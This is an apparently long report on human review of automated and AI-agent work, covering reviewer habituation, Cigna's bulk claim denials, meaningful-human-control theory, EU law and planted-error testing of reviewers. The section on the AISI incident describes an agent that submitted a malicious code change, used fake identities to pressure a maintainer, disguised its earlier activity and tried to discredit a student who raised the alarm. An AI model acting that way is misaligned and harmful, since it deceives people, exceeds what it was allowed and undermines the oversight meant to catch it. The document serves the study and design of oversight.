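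Automated checks deserve the same suspicion. Anthropic reports that the classifier blocked an action in about 10% of sessions at the software company Gusto, and presents this as evidence that the classifier is effective. It might be, but the percentage would also rise if the classifier blocked harmless actions more often.

### Reviewers of agents' code over seven months

A rising approval rate is as ambiguous as a high one. Users approved 93% of prompts according to Anthropic's earlier post, compared with 97% in August. Users might have become less attentive, or the agent might have started proposing better commands. The second 2026 study used public code review records to try to separate explanations like these.

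In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) studied 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten pull requests from AI coding agents. The pull requests were submitted to GitHub projects with at least 100 stars, a rough sign of popularity, and most came from four agents: GitHub Copilot, Devin, OpenAI's Codex and Cursor. The 400 people wrote 11,429 reviews over about seven months in 2025. The researchers compared the earlier half of each person's reviews with the later half, so a change in who was reviewing cannot explain a difference between the halves.

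Approvals rose from 30.1% in the early half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the late half. About 52% of the reviewers became more approving, 28% became less approving and the rest did not change. When each person's reviews were divided into ten consecutive groups, approvals rose from 27.9% in the first group to 42.4% in the last, while requests for changes fell from 11.2% to 5.6%.

These approval rates look low beside Anthropic's 97% because GitHub reviewers can comment without giving a verdict, and more than half of the reviews in both the first and last groups contained only comments. Among reviews with a verdict, the share of approvals rose from about 71% to about 88%.

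The reviewers also wrote less. The number of comments on specific lines of code fell by 22%, from 1.01 to 0.79 per review, and the number of words in them fell by 28%, from 18.6 to 13.5. The median time from when a pull request was opened to when it was reviewed rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours, but that includes time spent waiting for a reviewer, so it doesn't mean that reviewers read for longer.

Yu and colleagues checked several other explanations for the rise in approvals. The agents' pull requests did not get smaller, so size does not explain it. People who reviewed the work of several agents began approving most of those agents' work more often, by similar amounts, which counts against the explanation that a single product improved. The researchers also collected reviews of pull requests that people had written for the same projects. In January 2025, reviewers approved agents' code 30.7%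 of the time and people's code 37.8% of the time. By June, the rate for people's code had fallen to 29.1%, about ten percentage points below the rate for agents' code, whereas a general drift towards leniency would have raised both rates.

The comparison with human code is useful but not decisive. It uses monthly averages because only 26 reviewers had enough data for a within-person comparison. Teams may also have given their simple tasks to agents as the year went on, leaving people with the harder ones. Approval of human code would then have fallen for reasons unrelated to trust.

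Yu and colleagues consider three explanations for the overall pattern:

- Reviewers learned from good experience that agents' code was more reliable than they had thought, and reasonably approved more of it.
- Their backlog grew, so pull requests waited longer and reviewers eventually resolved them by approving.
- Habituation set in, and reviewers inspected the code less after a run of good experiences.

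They favour habituation under a growing workload as the explanation, mainly because the reviewers whose approvals rose most also tended to be those whose comments fell most (a correlation of −0.56). They argue that if reviewers had only become more trusting for good reasons, they would have approved more but inspected as thoroughly as before.

That argument puts too much weight on comments. A reviewer comments mainly when she finds something to object to, so a person who reads every line of good code may write nothing. If the agents improved, approvals would rise and comments would fall even if inspection stayed the same. Some of the correlation is almost guaranteed, because approving a change usually takes fewer words than asking for corrections. The researchers also tried to separate experience from the passage of time, and found that a reviewer's number of past reviews predicted approval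 better than the date did. But the two rise together for any one reviewer, which makes their effects hard to separate.

Yu and colleagues acknowledge that they have no direct measure of the quality of the agents' code, and that all four main agents received updates during 2025. The study is therefore good evidence that people review agents' code differently as they gain experience, but weaker evidence that they miss more defects. A record of defects found later in approved pull requests would help to show whether they do. If the share of approved changes with serious defects had stayed level or fallen while approvals rose, the extra trust would look reasonable.

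The researchers recommend that teams rotate reviewers, show them their approval trends alongside data on later defects, and send long runs of approvals for a second inspection. The defect data would be the most useful of these. It is reasonable to check long runs of approvals for inattention, but a good reviewer will also produce them when the code is good.

### Seconds per claim at Cigna

Organisations were asking people to sign off automated decisions in bulk long before AI agents existed. One of the best documented examples is Cigna, a large American health insurer. Laws and regulations in many US states require a company doctor to review a claim before an insurer rejects it on medical grounds. Cigna uses software called PxDx, short for "procedure to diagnosis", which compares the code for a test or treatment with the diagnoses for which Cigna considers it necessary. Cigna automatically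 pays a claim if the codes match and otherwise sends it to a company doctor, called a medical director, who can sign off the denial.

In March 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported that Cigna's doctors had denied more than 300,000 claims this way over two months in 2022. The doctors spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each claim, according to internal documents. A former Cigna doctor described signing off 50 claims in about ten seconds. One medical director denied 121,000 claims in the two months, which would have taken about 40 hours at 1.2 seconds each. Cigna sent its doctors a monthly scorecard of the cases they had cleared.

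Cigna called the report "biased and incomplete", and its published reply described PxDx as simple code-matching with no algorithms or AI. It uses the process for about 50 low-cost tests and procedures, and only after the patient has had the treatment. Cigna pays 94% of the claims automatically and says that medical directors review the ones where the codes don't match. In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), a filing in which both sides of a lawsuit set out their positions, Cigna also disputed the 1.2-second figure and stated that its doctors look at the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information before they approve a denial.

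The time spent on each item can be better evidence than an approval rate, because a very short time rules out some kinds of review. A doctor can't open and read a patient's file in 1.2 seconds. But an average doesn't show how the doctors divided their time. If 50 claims had the same procedure and the same unacceptable diagnosis code, a doctor could spend a minute on the policy and apply one decision to all of them, which would average 1.2 seconds a claim. Whether this is adequate review depends on whether anything about a particular patient could have changed the decision.

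At least one of Cigna's denials was overturned. ProPublica followed a patient whose doctor suspected a vitamin D deficiency and ordered a $350 blood test, which confirmed it. Cigna refused to pay, and a second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because the records showed no earlier deficiency. An outside reviewer then read the medical record and found the test necessary, and Cigna paid. One reversal doesn't establish how often the denials were wrong, and appeals would reveal few of the errors, since Cigna had estimated that only 5% of people would appeal. Cigna's 94% figure doesn't measure the error rate either, because it covers the claims that the software paid, not the ones that the doctors were supposed to examine.

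Policyholders sued Cigna in California in July 2023. In March 2025 the US District Court for the Eastern District of California, in its *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants Motion to Dismiss* (2025), dismissed some of the claims, including the one for wrongly denied benefits, because the plaintiffs had not identified the plan terms that entitled them to payment. It let them proceed with a claim that Cigna had breached its duties to plan members. The plans required a medical director to decide what was medically necessary, and the court rejected Cigna's reading that an algorithm could decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button".

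The court ruled before any evidence had been tested, and it assumed that the plaintiffs' allegations were true. It decided what the plans required, and no court has yet found that Cigna's doctors failed to review claims. By August 2026 Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents, according to the *Joint Stipulation and Proposed Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), in which the parties asked for more time. They proposed that the plaintiffs ask the court by 29 October 2026 to let them represent a wider class of policyholders, with the last arguments on that request due in March 2027. The court had earlier set the trial for 30 November 2027. A similar lawsuit is under way in Connecticut.

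### A harmful contribution that a reviewer refused

Human review of an agent's work can also succeed, even when the agent is trying to get past it. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, was testing how well agents could solve a cybersecurity challenge. It had deliberately given them internet access and switched off the developers' misuse filters. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) reports that in 10 of 122 runs, agents took unauthorised actions directed at real people and organisations.

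In the most serious case, an agent submitted a malicious change to an open-source project. It created fake identities to press the project's maintainer, who decides which changes go in, to approve the change. When someone publicly challenged the change, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer refused the change, and AISI found no evidence of resulting real-world harm.

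The maintainer had help from a member of the public who, AISI reports, became suspicious of the code and opened it in an isolated environment. SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* (2026), which draws on a Reuters report, identifies him as a student at the University of Texas at Dallas who warned the maintainer about what the change contained. The agent then used a false account to try to discredit him.

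Unlike Anthropic's testers, these two people were dealing with a change from a stranger, and neither had a task waiting on its approval. They had one suspicious contribution to consider rather than the fifty-first prompt in a session. The student also examined the code itself in a safe place, where the agent's description of it could not mislead him. Each of these differences probably helped, but a single case cannot show which mattered most.

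AISI warns against taking much comfort from the outcome. In several cases, the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance rather than a technical barrier. AISI was alerted by its security team, which noticed unusual data leaving its systems, and not by the refusal. One refusal also does not establish a catch rate, because the malicious changes that maintainers accept may go unrecorded.

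## What makes human control meaningful

In the Cigna case, the court rejected the idea that an algorithm could decide what was medically necessary as long as a doctor pushed the button. The court didn't have to say what else the doctor should do. Philosophers and lawmakers have worked on that question for more than a decade, often under the name *meaningful human control*. For control to be meaningful in this sense, the system must respond to human reasons, and some person must properly bear responsibility for it.

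### From weapons to software

The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from the debate on autonomous weapons, which, once launched, select and attack targets without further human intervention. Campaigners proposed that people, not computers, should remain in control of decisions to use lethal force, and therefore morally responsible for them. The principle won wide support among scholars and governments. But Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, pointed out that policymakers and engineers had no detailed theory of what such control meant, so they couldn't derive rules or designs from the principle.

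The word "meaningful" was supposed to exclude an operator who presses a button by reflex when a light comes on. She is present but lacks the information or the options to influence the decision. Critics of autonomous weapons also worried about a *responsibility gap*, in which harm occurs but no person meets the conditions for moral responsibility. If a weapon kills civilians by mistake, the commander may have been unable to foresee it, and the programmer may have had no part in the attack.

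Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven built their theory on Fischer and Ravizza's 1998 philosophical account of when people are responsible for ordinary actions. On that account, a person is responsible for an action only if the process that leads to it responds to reasons and is the person's own. A man with agoraphobia who knows he should go outside to help someone, but can't make himself do it, fails the first requirement. Someone who acts under brainwashing fails the second. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat a machine as part of the process through which people act, so the two requirements become conditions on the machine and the people around it.

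### Tracking

The first condition is *tracking*, which means that the system has to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the relevant people and to the facts that bear on those reasons. Tracking depends on what the system would have done if the facts or reasons had been different, an idea from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge. For example, a working thermometer tracks the temperature of a room because it would show something else if the room were colder, while a broken one may show the right temperature by luck.

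Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give the example of an image classifier that seemed to tell wolves from huskies without mistakes but relied on snow in the background, which appeared in most of the wolf photographs. It would have classified a husky in the snow as a wolf.

Agents that check one another can rely on a feature that usually accompanies the right answer instead of checking the answer itself. Suppose a company's agents prepare refunds, and a checking agent approves every refund that has a complete form. Nearly all complete forms belong to genuine refunds, so the checker's record looks excellent. But it also approves fraudulent claims with complete forms, because it doesn't check whether the company owes the customer money. A person who reviews the finished refunds corrects this only if she would reject the fraudulent ones. If she sees only the same forms, she is relying on the same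 evidence as the checker.

For a reviewer, the counterfactual test has a rough statistical equivalent. With $d$ for the catch rate and $f$ for the false-alarm rate,

$$d - f = P(\text{reject} \mid \text{faulty}) - P(\text{reject} \mid \text{sound}).$$

When $d - f$ is zero, a fault doesn't affect the reviewer's decision. For example, a reviewer who rejects items at random has $d = f$ and tracks nothing. The formula only approximates tracking, because tracking requires the right response across a wide range of circumstances, including some that haven't come up yet. A single average can also hide a kind of fault that she never catches.

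The tracking condition applies to the whole system, and the relevant reasons may be those of designers or legislators instead of the operator's. A pipeline whose automated tests covered everything the company cares about could therefore satisfy the condition even if nobody read the output. So the fact that a reviewer approves everything doesn't prove that a system is out of control. But if the tests provide the control, it comes from the people who wrote them, and the company shouldn't credit it to the reviewer's approval.

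Tracking also doesn't make a system good. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that a commander who knowingly uses a weapon for an unlawful attack may have full control of the weapon, which is why she is to blame for the attack.

### Tracing

The second condition is *tracing*. At least one person involved in designing or using the system must understand what it can do, what effects it might have, and that others may justifiably hold her to account for those effects.

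The name "tracing" comes from cases like drunk driving. A driver may be too drunk to control the car when he crashes, but his responsibility traces back to his decision to drink when he knew he would be driving. Responsibility for what a system does can likewise lie with someone who made a decision much earlier, such as a designer.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe how a gap can open even when everyone means well, because no single person both knows a weapon's limits and feels responsible for its use. The programmers know the limits but don't feel responsible, because they expect commanders to make the moral decisions. The commanders accept that responsibility but overestimate the weapon.

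Final-output review can also separate knowledge of a system's limits from responsibility for its output. Suppose the engineer who set up the agents' checks knows that none of them examines how a program stores passwords, but assumes that the human reviewer looks at security. The reviewer knows that her name is on the approval, but she sees a long list of passed checks in the agents' summary and assumes that security was among them. The review may even have helped create the gap, because without it the engineer would have known that nobody else was checking security.

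Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven discuss a pilot who must check before flying that the aircraft's systems will let him do what he ought to do. He can't inspect everything, so he relies on engineers and mechanics, and the designers have a duty to give him an aircraft he can check. By the same reasoning, a reviewer who agrees to approve 200 items a day at 108 seconds each should first ask whether that is long enough to find a fault. If the company gives her no way to find out, more of the responsibility for what she misses falls on the people who designed her job.

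### Four conditions for the reviewer

Tracking and tracing apply to a whole arrangement of people and machines. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) ask what the individual overseer needs. They take the purpose of oversight to be reducing risk, and argue that an overseer is effective if and only if she meets four conditions. The first three together make her morally responsible, so they summarize effectiveness as moral responsibility plus fitting intentions.

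*Causal power* means that the reviewer can make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. Sterz and colleagues contrast this with "pseudo-options", such as a stop button that doesn't work. The clearest sign that a reviewer lacks causal power is that an item reaches customers after she has rejected it, or before she has decided. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, warns that when a review is only advisory, a rejection can be recorded and the change can still run. With an effective gate, the change can't run without approval. A company can test its gate by having a reviewer reject a harmless item and checking whether it goes out.

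*Epistemic access* means that the reviewer knows enough about the situation, including what the system is doing, what could go wrong and what she could do about it. She doesn't need to know everything. She probably lacked epistemic access if a log shows that she approved a change without opening any of the changed files, or if she can't name anything that would have made her reject the item. Sometimes the material she is given doesn't reveal the fault, so reading it more closely won't help.

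*Self-control* means that she can choose any of the available actions and carry it through, which includes keeping her attention on the task. Sterz and colleagues imagine someone who oversees a fleet of self-driving vehicles, a job so uneventful that a normal person's mind would wander. She lacks self-control in this sense, though she has done nothing wrong. A company would see the problem if the same reviewer caught planted errors in her first hour and missed similar ones in her sixth. The decline among Anthropic's testers may have been an example.

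An overseer has *fitting intentions* if she wants to reduce the risk while giving other interests their proper weight. She may lack them if she has a second role. In one of Sterz and colleagues' examples, a manager has to keep hiring fair and also invite only the best candidates, and the two duties conflict when the only way to correct an unfairness is to invite someone who looks less suitable. Procedures can also affect a reviewer's intentions. If she has to file a report only when she overrides the system, she has a reason to agree with it. Her intentions would be in doubt if her own notes recorded a serious fault in something she approved, or if she stopped rejecting work whenever a delivery deadline approached. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), which builds on the four conditions, suggests that making the work more motivating could make the right intentions more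 likely, but concedes that designers may not be able to stop people with conflicting interests.

These signs can show that a condition is missing, but their absence doesn't show that the condition holds. The definitions use words such as "sufficient" and "fitting", which Sterz and colleagues left vague on purpose because different settings need different levels of knowledge and power. That is reasonable for a general theory, but it means an organisation can't establish that its reviewers are effective by going through the list, because the obvious way to find out whether a reviewer knows enough is to see whether she catches the faults.

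The conditions are more useful for explaining a poor catch rate. If a reviewer's rejections have no effect, training her won't help. A reviewer also needs to understand what she is reviewing before a better stop button can help.

### What European law requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act is the most detailed legal rule on human oversight. It covers systems the Act classes as high-risk, such as those used in recruitment and lending, so most of the coding work that agents now do falls outside it. It requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use (European Commission, *Article 14*). The oversight must aim to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights.

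Under the fourth paragraph, the provider must enable overseers, "as appropriate and proportionate", to do five things:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for anomalies
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene or stop the system safely

A pipeline like Stripe's, in which engineers can watch a run but can't interrupt it, might not satisfy the last item if it were used for a high-risk purpose. The provider could perhaps argue that the work runs on an isolated machine and that a person can still reject the result.

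The second item is unusual because it writes a psychological finding into law. But awareness is a weak remedy. In Skitka's second experiment, even teaching participants about the errors reduced only one of the two kinds. *Automation bias in the AI Act* examines how hard the duty is to enforce, and argues that the Act's focus on providers doesn't deal adequately with design and context as causes of the bias. For instance, the company that uses the system largely determines the overseers' workload. Sterz and colleagues note that another provision of the Act does require that company to ensure its overseers have the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

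Article 14 has a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. At least two competent people must separately verify a match before anyone acts on it. EU or national law can waive this requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum. Separate verification is important because there is evidence that people watch less carefully when they share the task.

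None of this applies yet. In July 2026 the EU adopted the Digital Omnibus on AI, a regulation that postpones the rules for high-risk systems (the text is on EUR-Lex, the EU's database of laws). Article 14 will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's third annex, which include recruitment and lending, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. For most systems already on the market by then, it will apply only if their design later changes significantly.

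The technical standards that should spell out what the article requires in practice are also late. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), last updated in October 2026, reports that the standards bodies had published one standard for high-risk AI, on quality management, and were still developing the rest. Courts will eventually have to decide what "effectively" means.

Since 2018, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, has restricted decisions about people that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. Under the European data protection authorities' guidance on the article, a company cannot avoid the restriction by adding a person whose involvement is only a token gesture. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider all the relevant data.

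The Amsterdam Court of Appeal applied this kind of test in April 2023, in a case brought by drivers whose accounts Uber had deactivated over alleged fraud. Uber argued that its staff had reviewed the decisions. The court held that Uber hadn't shown that their involvement was much more than symbolic, and treated the decisions as automated. A company that makes this argument needs evidence of what its reviewers did.

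The two legal tests match the four conditions unevenly. The middle column below largely follows Sterz and colleagues' own comparison.

| Condition | AI Act, Article 14 | Guidance on GDPR, Article 22 |
|---|---|---|
| Causal power | Overseers can override, reverse or stop | Authority to change the decision |
| Epistemic access | Overseers can understand the system and interpret its output | Competence; all the relevant data |
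| Self-control | Freedom not to use the output; awareness of automation bias | No direct equivalent |
| Fitting intentions | Little direct equivalent | No direct equivalent |

Both tests mainly concern what the reviewer is in a position to do. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, also considers results. Its *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025) defines meaningful oversight as active involvement that improves the quality of the system's decisions, rather than a formality or symbolic gesture. It defines effective oversight as having a tangible, positive impact on outcomes, for example by preventing harm. The document states that it is not a legal interpretation, so these definitions are not binding.

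The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) gives the example of the algorithm that England's exam regulator, Ofqual, used to set school grades in 2020. About 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual had an external advisory group, but the group could not change how Ofqual applied the algorithm. The EDPS also recommends that organisations treat a system as if it were operating autonomously when its operators rely heavily on its recommendations.

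Defining oversight by its results is closer to what a company needs to know, but it can leave out careful review. A reviewer who carefully examines a hundred sound items and approves them all has improved nothing, yet her review was not a formality. The definition works better if it covers what she would have done with a faulty item, which is the kind of counterfactual the tracking condition uses.

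### Can people do what the rules require?

Ben Green (2022), who researches government use of algorithms, compared 41 policies on human oversight with research on how people use algorithms. He concluded that people generally can't do what the policies prescribe. He also argued that the policies can do harm, because the presence of a human overseer makes a flawed system look acceptable. According to Sterz and colleagues, he proposes that institutions should have evidence that people can oversee a system before requiring them to do so.

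Sterz and colleagues consider the evidence more mixed. They point to studies in which human operators did identify a system's errors, and to research on what helps operators do so. They also warn against dismissing oversight before anyone has clearly defined effective oversight. The maintainer who refused the malicious change in AISI's tests would also support their view. But Green can accept that such cases show people can catch errors under some conditions, because he objects to policies that assume they will.

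In practice the two positions are fairly close, since both allow for a reviewer whose ability someone has tested. They differ most over what to assume before that testing, and Green's caution seems right for irreversible decisions. A company that hasn't tested its reviewers has no good reason to rely on them to stop a bad payment, given how few dangerous commands Anthropic's testers blocked.

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish raised a different worry, that an operator with little real control can become a "moral crumple zone". Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, the operator takes the blame for an accident and so protects the technology and the company behind it. A reviewer who approves an item every 108 seconds could easily end up in this position, because her name is on every failure.

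The law gives her limited protection. Under the guidance on Article 22, a company can't use a token reviewer to present an automated decision as a human one, but this rule protects the person the decision is about and doesn't stop the company from blaming its employee. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven think it is unfair to blame people who lacked the relevant control, and that such blame may be hard to enforce in court when the charge depends on what the person knew and intended.

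People without control also seem to feel less responsible. *Don't blame me* (2026) reports an experiment in which participants oversaw a drone that crashed. Those who had no meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable than those who had one, and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and the crash. The experiment measured how overseers see themselves, so it doesn't test Elish's claim about whom others blame. If both findings hold for reviewers of agents' work, a reviewer without control is a poor safeguard against errors, because they will feel little responsibility beforehand even though they will receive much of the blame afterwards.

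A third position is that the moment of approval gets too much attention. In the weapons debate, Roorda argued that commanders can keep control without anyone approving each attack, as long as they follow a proper targeting procedure, such as NATO's, before deploying the weapon. Others, including Asaro, insist that a person must decide on each attack shortly before it begins.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agree with Roorda that control doesn't require a person to be close to the event in time or space. They add that designers can change the surroundings as well as the machine. A self-driving car that can't deal safely with cyclists may still be under control if it has its own lane.

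They doubt, though, that existing procedures are enough, because an official duty to assess an autonomous weapon doesn't give a commander the ability to do so. Before deploying one, she would have to judge, among other things, its accuracy, its ability to comply with the law of war, its resistance to tampering and whether her staff could switch it off in time.

The same doubt applies to a person who sets limits for a group of agents and leaves them to work overnight. To rely on an instruction such as "make only small changes", she has to foresee how the agents will interpret it. She needs less foresight if they run on an isolated machine, because the isolation contains mistakes whatever the agents were trying to do. Setting limits in advance is therefore an alternative to approving every item, but it works best when the limits don't depend on the agents' judgement. It probably wouldn't satisfy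 Article 14 on its own, since the article requires that people be able to oversee a high-risk system while it is in use.

### What a measure would have to capture

Research on oversight has done little to quantify these tests. Chaturvedi, Ahmad and colleagues (2026), in *LAAF*, reviewed 122 studies on accountability for systems built on language models. They found that researchers often invoke human oversight without stating who reviews, what evidence the reviewers use and what authority they have to overrule. They also found no shared metrics for accountability and no measurement of oversight or redress.

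If the philosophical and legal tests are right, a measure should start with how much a fault changes the reviewer's decision. This requires comparing her decisions on faulty and sound items, under her normal workload and both early and late in the day. A rejection should count only if it changes what happens to the item. The measure also has to distinguish faults she overlooked from faults she couldn't have seen, because only the first kind are evidence about her attention. Since both Article 14 and Sterz and colleagues treat reducing risk as the purpose of oversight, catching ten spelling mistakes can't make up for missing an error in one irreversible payment.

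The measure should credit the reviewer only with what her review adds. The tracking condition can hold because of good automated tests, so a company that wants to know whether its final approval makes any difference has to separate the reviewer's contribution from that of the tests.

Tracing is harder to express as a rate, because a catch rate doesn't show whether anyone both understands the system and accepts responsibility for it. A company can find out by separately asking the reviewer and the engineer who designed the agents' checks which kinds of fault each expects the other to find. If each expects the other to find security faults, the company has identified a responsibility gap before an accident reveals it.

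## Measuring what a reviewer catches

A company that wants to compare its reviewers' decisions on faulty and sound items usually has some data already. Its review software records when a reviewer opened an item and what they decided, and often whether they changed anything or opened the attached evidence. These records take almost no effort to collect and can point to a problem, but, like approval counts, they can't be used to calculate a catch rate.

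### What review logs can show

*Making Agents More Consistent* (Weber and Taneja, 2026) describes a system that turns an agent's repeated tasks into fixed scripts, each of which a person must authorise. It proposes logging how long each reviewer takes to decide, how often they reject and how often they open the evidence. Its warning signs are approvals within seconds, evidence that nobody opens and three months without a rejection. These are sensible grounds for suspicion, but each can have an innocent explanation.

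Review time is probably the easiest measure to misread. A slow approval may only mean a long wait in the queue, as it may have in Yu and colleagues' study of GitHub reviewers. Even if timing starts when the reviewer opens the item, it includes breaks for lunch and phone calls. Short times mislead too, because an expert may recognise a routine change at once. Jarmak warns that speed isn't negligence, and suggests using such signals to decide where to try a remedy rather than to conclude that someone was careless.

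The edit rate, the share of items that the reviewer changes, has a different fault, which is that it counts style edits as well as corrections. A reviewer who rewrites the headings of every report has a high edit rate and may never have checked a figure. Her rate will fall when the agents learn the house style, even if she checks as much as before.

Comment counts are also hard to interpret. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) counted human comments on pull requests in open-source AI projects. By June 2026, comments per thousand lines of code had fallen to 36% of their early-2024 level where the code showed traces of AI use, and to 46% where it didn't. People still reviewed about 80% of the pull requests without such traces, so a count of reviews would have shown no change in that group. Reviewers may well have been paying less attention, but longer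 or better code could also explain the fall in comments.

In *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, a framework for AI in software security, Ghanem (2026) suggests judging a reviewer's rejections by comparing how often she overrides the machine with how often the machine is wrong. He argues that a person who never overrides a machine with a known error rate is not reviewing. This holds over thousands of items, but if 2% of items are faulty, a reviewer who has seen only 30 has a 55% chance of having seen no faulty ones ($0.98^{30} \approx 0.55$). Even if the two rates match exactly, she may be rejecting the wrong items.

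A reviewer can open the evidence without reading it. A careful engineer may ignore the evidence panel and run the code on her own machine, where the review software records nothing. Once staff know that the company counts clicks and seconds, they can open every panel and wait a minute before approving. A good score is much harder to fake when the company tests whether they found a particular fault.

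### How to plant an error

A *planted error* is a known, harmless defect that a company puts into the review queue to test whether the reviewer catches it. Auditing ordinary work can also reveal missed defects, but slowly. Jarmak illustrates this with 1,000 items, of which 20 are defective. A representative sample of 100 contains two defective items, so each one the reviewer misses lowers the measured detection rate by 50 percentage points.

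The company first has to choose which faults to plant, preferably from a record of errors that its own reviewers missed. The faults should include omissions as well as mistakes. For *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to AI reviewing systems. The best system caught 71, and the systems together caught 93. The seven that every system missed were all omissions, where Litvak had deleted information instead of inserting a mistake.

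Each planted error then has to look like the agents' own work. Suppose the company's agents prepare payments to suppliers, and the planted error is a wrong bank account. Real errors reach the reviewer with a confident summary and passed checks, so this one should too. *A semi-autonomous multi-agent pipeline for high-energy astrophysics research with enforced provenance* (2026) planted four of its six kinds of defect twice, once with an automated test that exposed the defect and once with a test that missed it. The second version is more useful for testing a human reviewer at the end of a pipeline, since the agents would normally have dealt with the first. Someone with no time limit also has to confirm that the error is visible in the material the reviewer gets.

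Ghanem recommends adding matched items without faults. The company needs these *controls* to measure false alarms, and they also prevent a reviewer from doing well by rejecting anything that resembles a test.

To hide the planted items, the company should send them at random times through the usual channel, under the usual agent's name, with nothing odd in the date or reference number. Ghanem would keep the collection of planted items secret and rotate it. As few people as possible should know which items are planted, and none of those people should work beside the reviewer.

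Before sending the first test item, the company needs a way to block it whatever the reviewer decides. It could keep a list that reviewers can't see and have the release system refuse everything on it. The company should try this block on an item that would do no harm if it got through. If it altered a real payment to make the test item, it must also make sure the correct payment goes out afterwards. Anthropic avoided the problem by changing only the text its testers saw.

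Scoring a reviewer takes judgement because the reason for each rejection matters. A reviewer who sends the payment back because of a spelling mistake hasn't caught the wrong bank account. In the astrophysics pipeline, the AI model in charge of review rejected work in 46 cases with a planted defect, and in 44 of them it did so because of that defect. Some models also rejected many of the supposedly clean controls, but most of their objections were to real weaknesses in the code or its tests. The company therefore has to check why a control was rejected before counting the rejection as a false alarm.

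*To Err Is Human* (2025) tested an AI checker on published AI papers and measured the share of mistakes it found separately from its false alarms. To calculate the share found, the researchers planted 90 mistakes and ignored any the papers already contained. To measure false alarms, people judged which of the checker's complaints about 60 papers were real.

### Airport screening

Many airports have used planted errors since the early 2000s, under the name *threat image projection*. Software adds a stored X-ray picture of a gun, knife or bomb to the X-ray of a real passenger's bag, and records whether the screener reports it. No weapon is present, so a miss does no harm. The method also gives screeners regular feedback, which they would otherwise seldom get because real threats are rare.

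Before it adopted the system, the US Transportation Security Administration (TSA) had little information about what its screeners detected. *Airport Passenger Screening* reported in 2003 that the agency relied mainly on covert tests, which the TSA regarded as a snapshot of performance. By 2016 managers had to examine the projection scores every month, according to *Aviation Security* (2016), a report by the US Congress's auditor, the GAO.

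The US scores are secret, but European researchers have published some. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, found that screeners at one European airport caught 88% of the projected threats. They cite earlier studies with rates of about 80% and 90%.

These rates are far above the 13.6% of dangerous commands that Anthropic's testers blocked, but the comparison isn't fair. Airport screeners are trained to find a small set of objects, and finding them is their whole job. The projected images also make threats less rare, which should help screeners catch them. Still, the results suggest that a low catch rate isn't inevitable when people review the same kind of thing all day.

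The American programme also had gaps in its data. GAO found that nearly 14% of airports reported no projection results in the 2013 fiscal year. When airports changed their X-ray machines, software incompatibilities had left the projection turned off for long periods. A company that measures its reviewers with planted errors therefore has to check that the errors are still being planted.

### Catching more and discriminating less

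A baggage screener who flagged every bag would catch every threat, even with no skill at spotting them. Psychologists use *signal detection theory* to separate skill from a readiness to flag, and *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) applies it to people who monitor AI systems.

In this theory, examining an item leaves the reviewer with some amount of suspicion. Faulty items usually arouse more suspicion than sound ones, but the two groups overlap. The reviewer rejects any item that arouses more suspicion than her threshold. If she lowers the threshold, she catches more faults but also rejects more sound work.

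The usual symbols are $H$ for the catch rate (the "hit rate") and $F$ for the false-alarm rate. Her *sensitivity*, which measures how well she tells faulty items from sound ones, is

$$d' = z(H) - z(F),$$

where $z$ converts a percentage into a position on the standard bell curve. For example, $z(50\%) = 0$ and $z(90\%) = 1.28$. The symbol $d'$ is pronounced "d-prime". It equals the distance between the average suspicion for faulty and for sound items, in units of their spread. Her threshold is

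$$c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,[z(H) + z(F)].$$

A positive $c$ means the reviewer needs a lot of evidence before she rejects an item, and a negative $c$ means she rejects readily. Here are two reviewers who each check the hypothetical company's full daily queue of 8 faulty and 392 sound items.

| | Reviewer A | Reviewer B |
|---|---|---|
| Catch rate, $H$ | 60% | 90% |
| False-alarm rate, $F$ | 10% | 50% |
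| Sensitivity, $d'$ | 1.53 | 1.28 |
| Threshold, $c$ | 0.51 | −0.64 |
| Faulty items caught per day | 4.8 | 7.2 |
| Sound items rejected per day | 39 | 196 |

Reviewer B catches more faults but is worse at telling them from sound work. If A lowered her threshold until she too rejected half the sound items, the theory predicts that she would catch 94% of the faulty ones. B's extra catches come from her lower threshold, which also leads to 157 additional wrong rejections a day. That tradeoff might be worthwhile for irreversible payments, but it would be absurd for spelling corrections.

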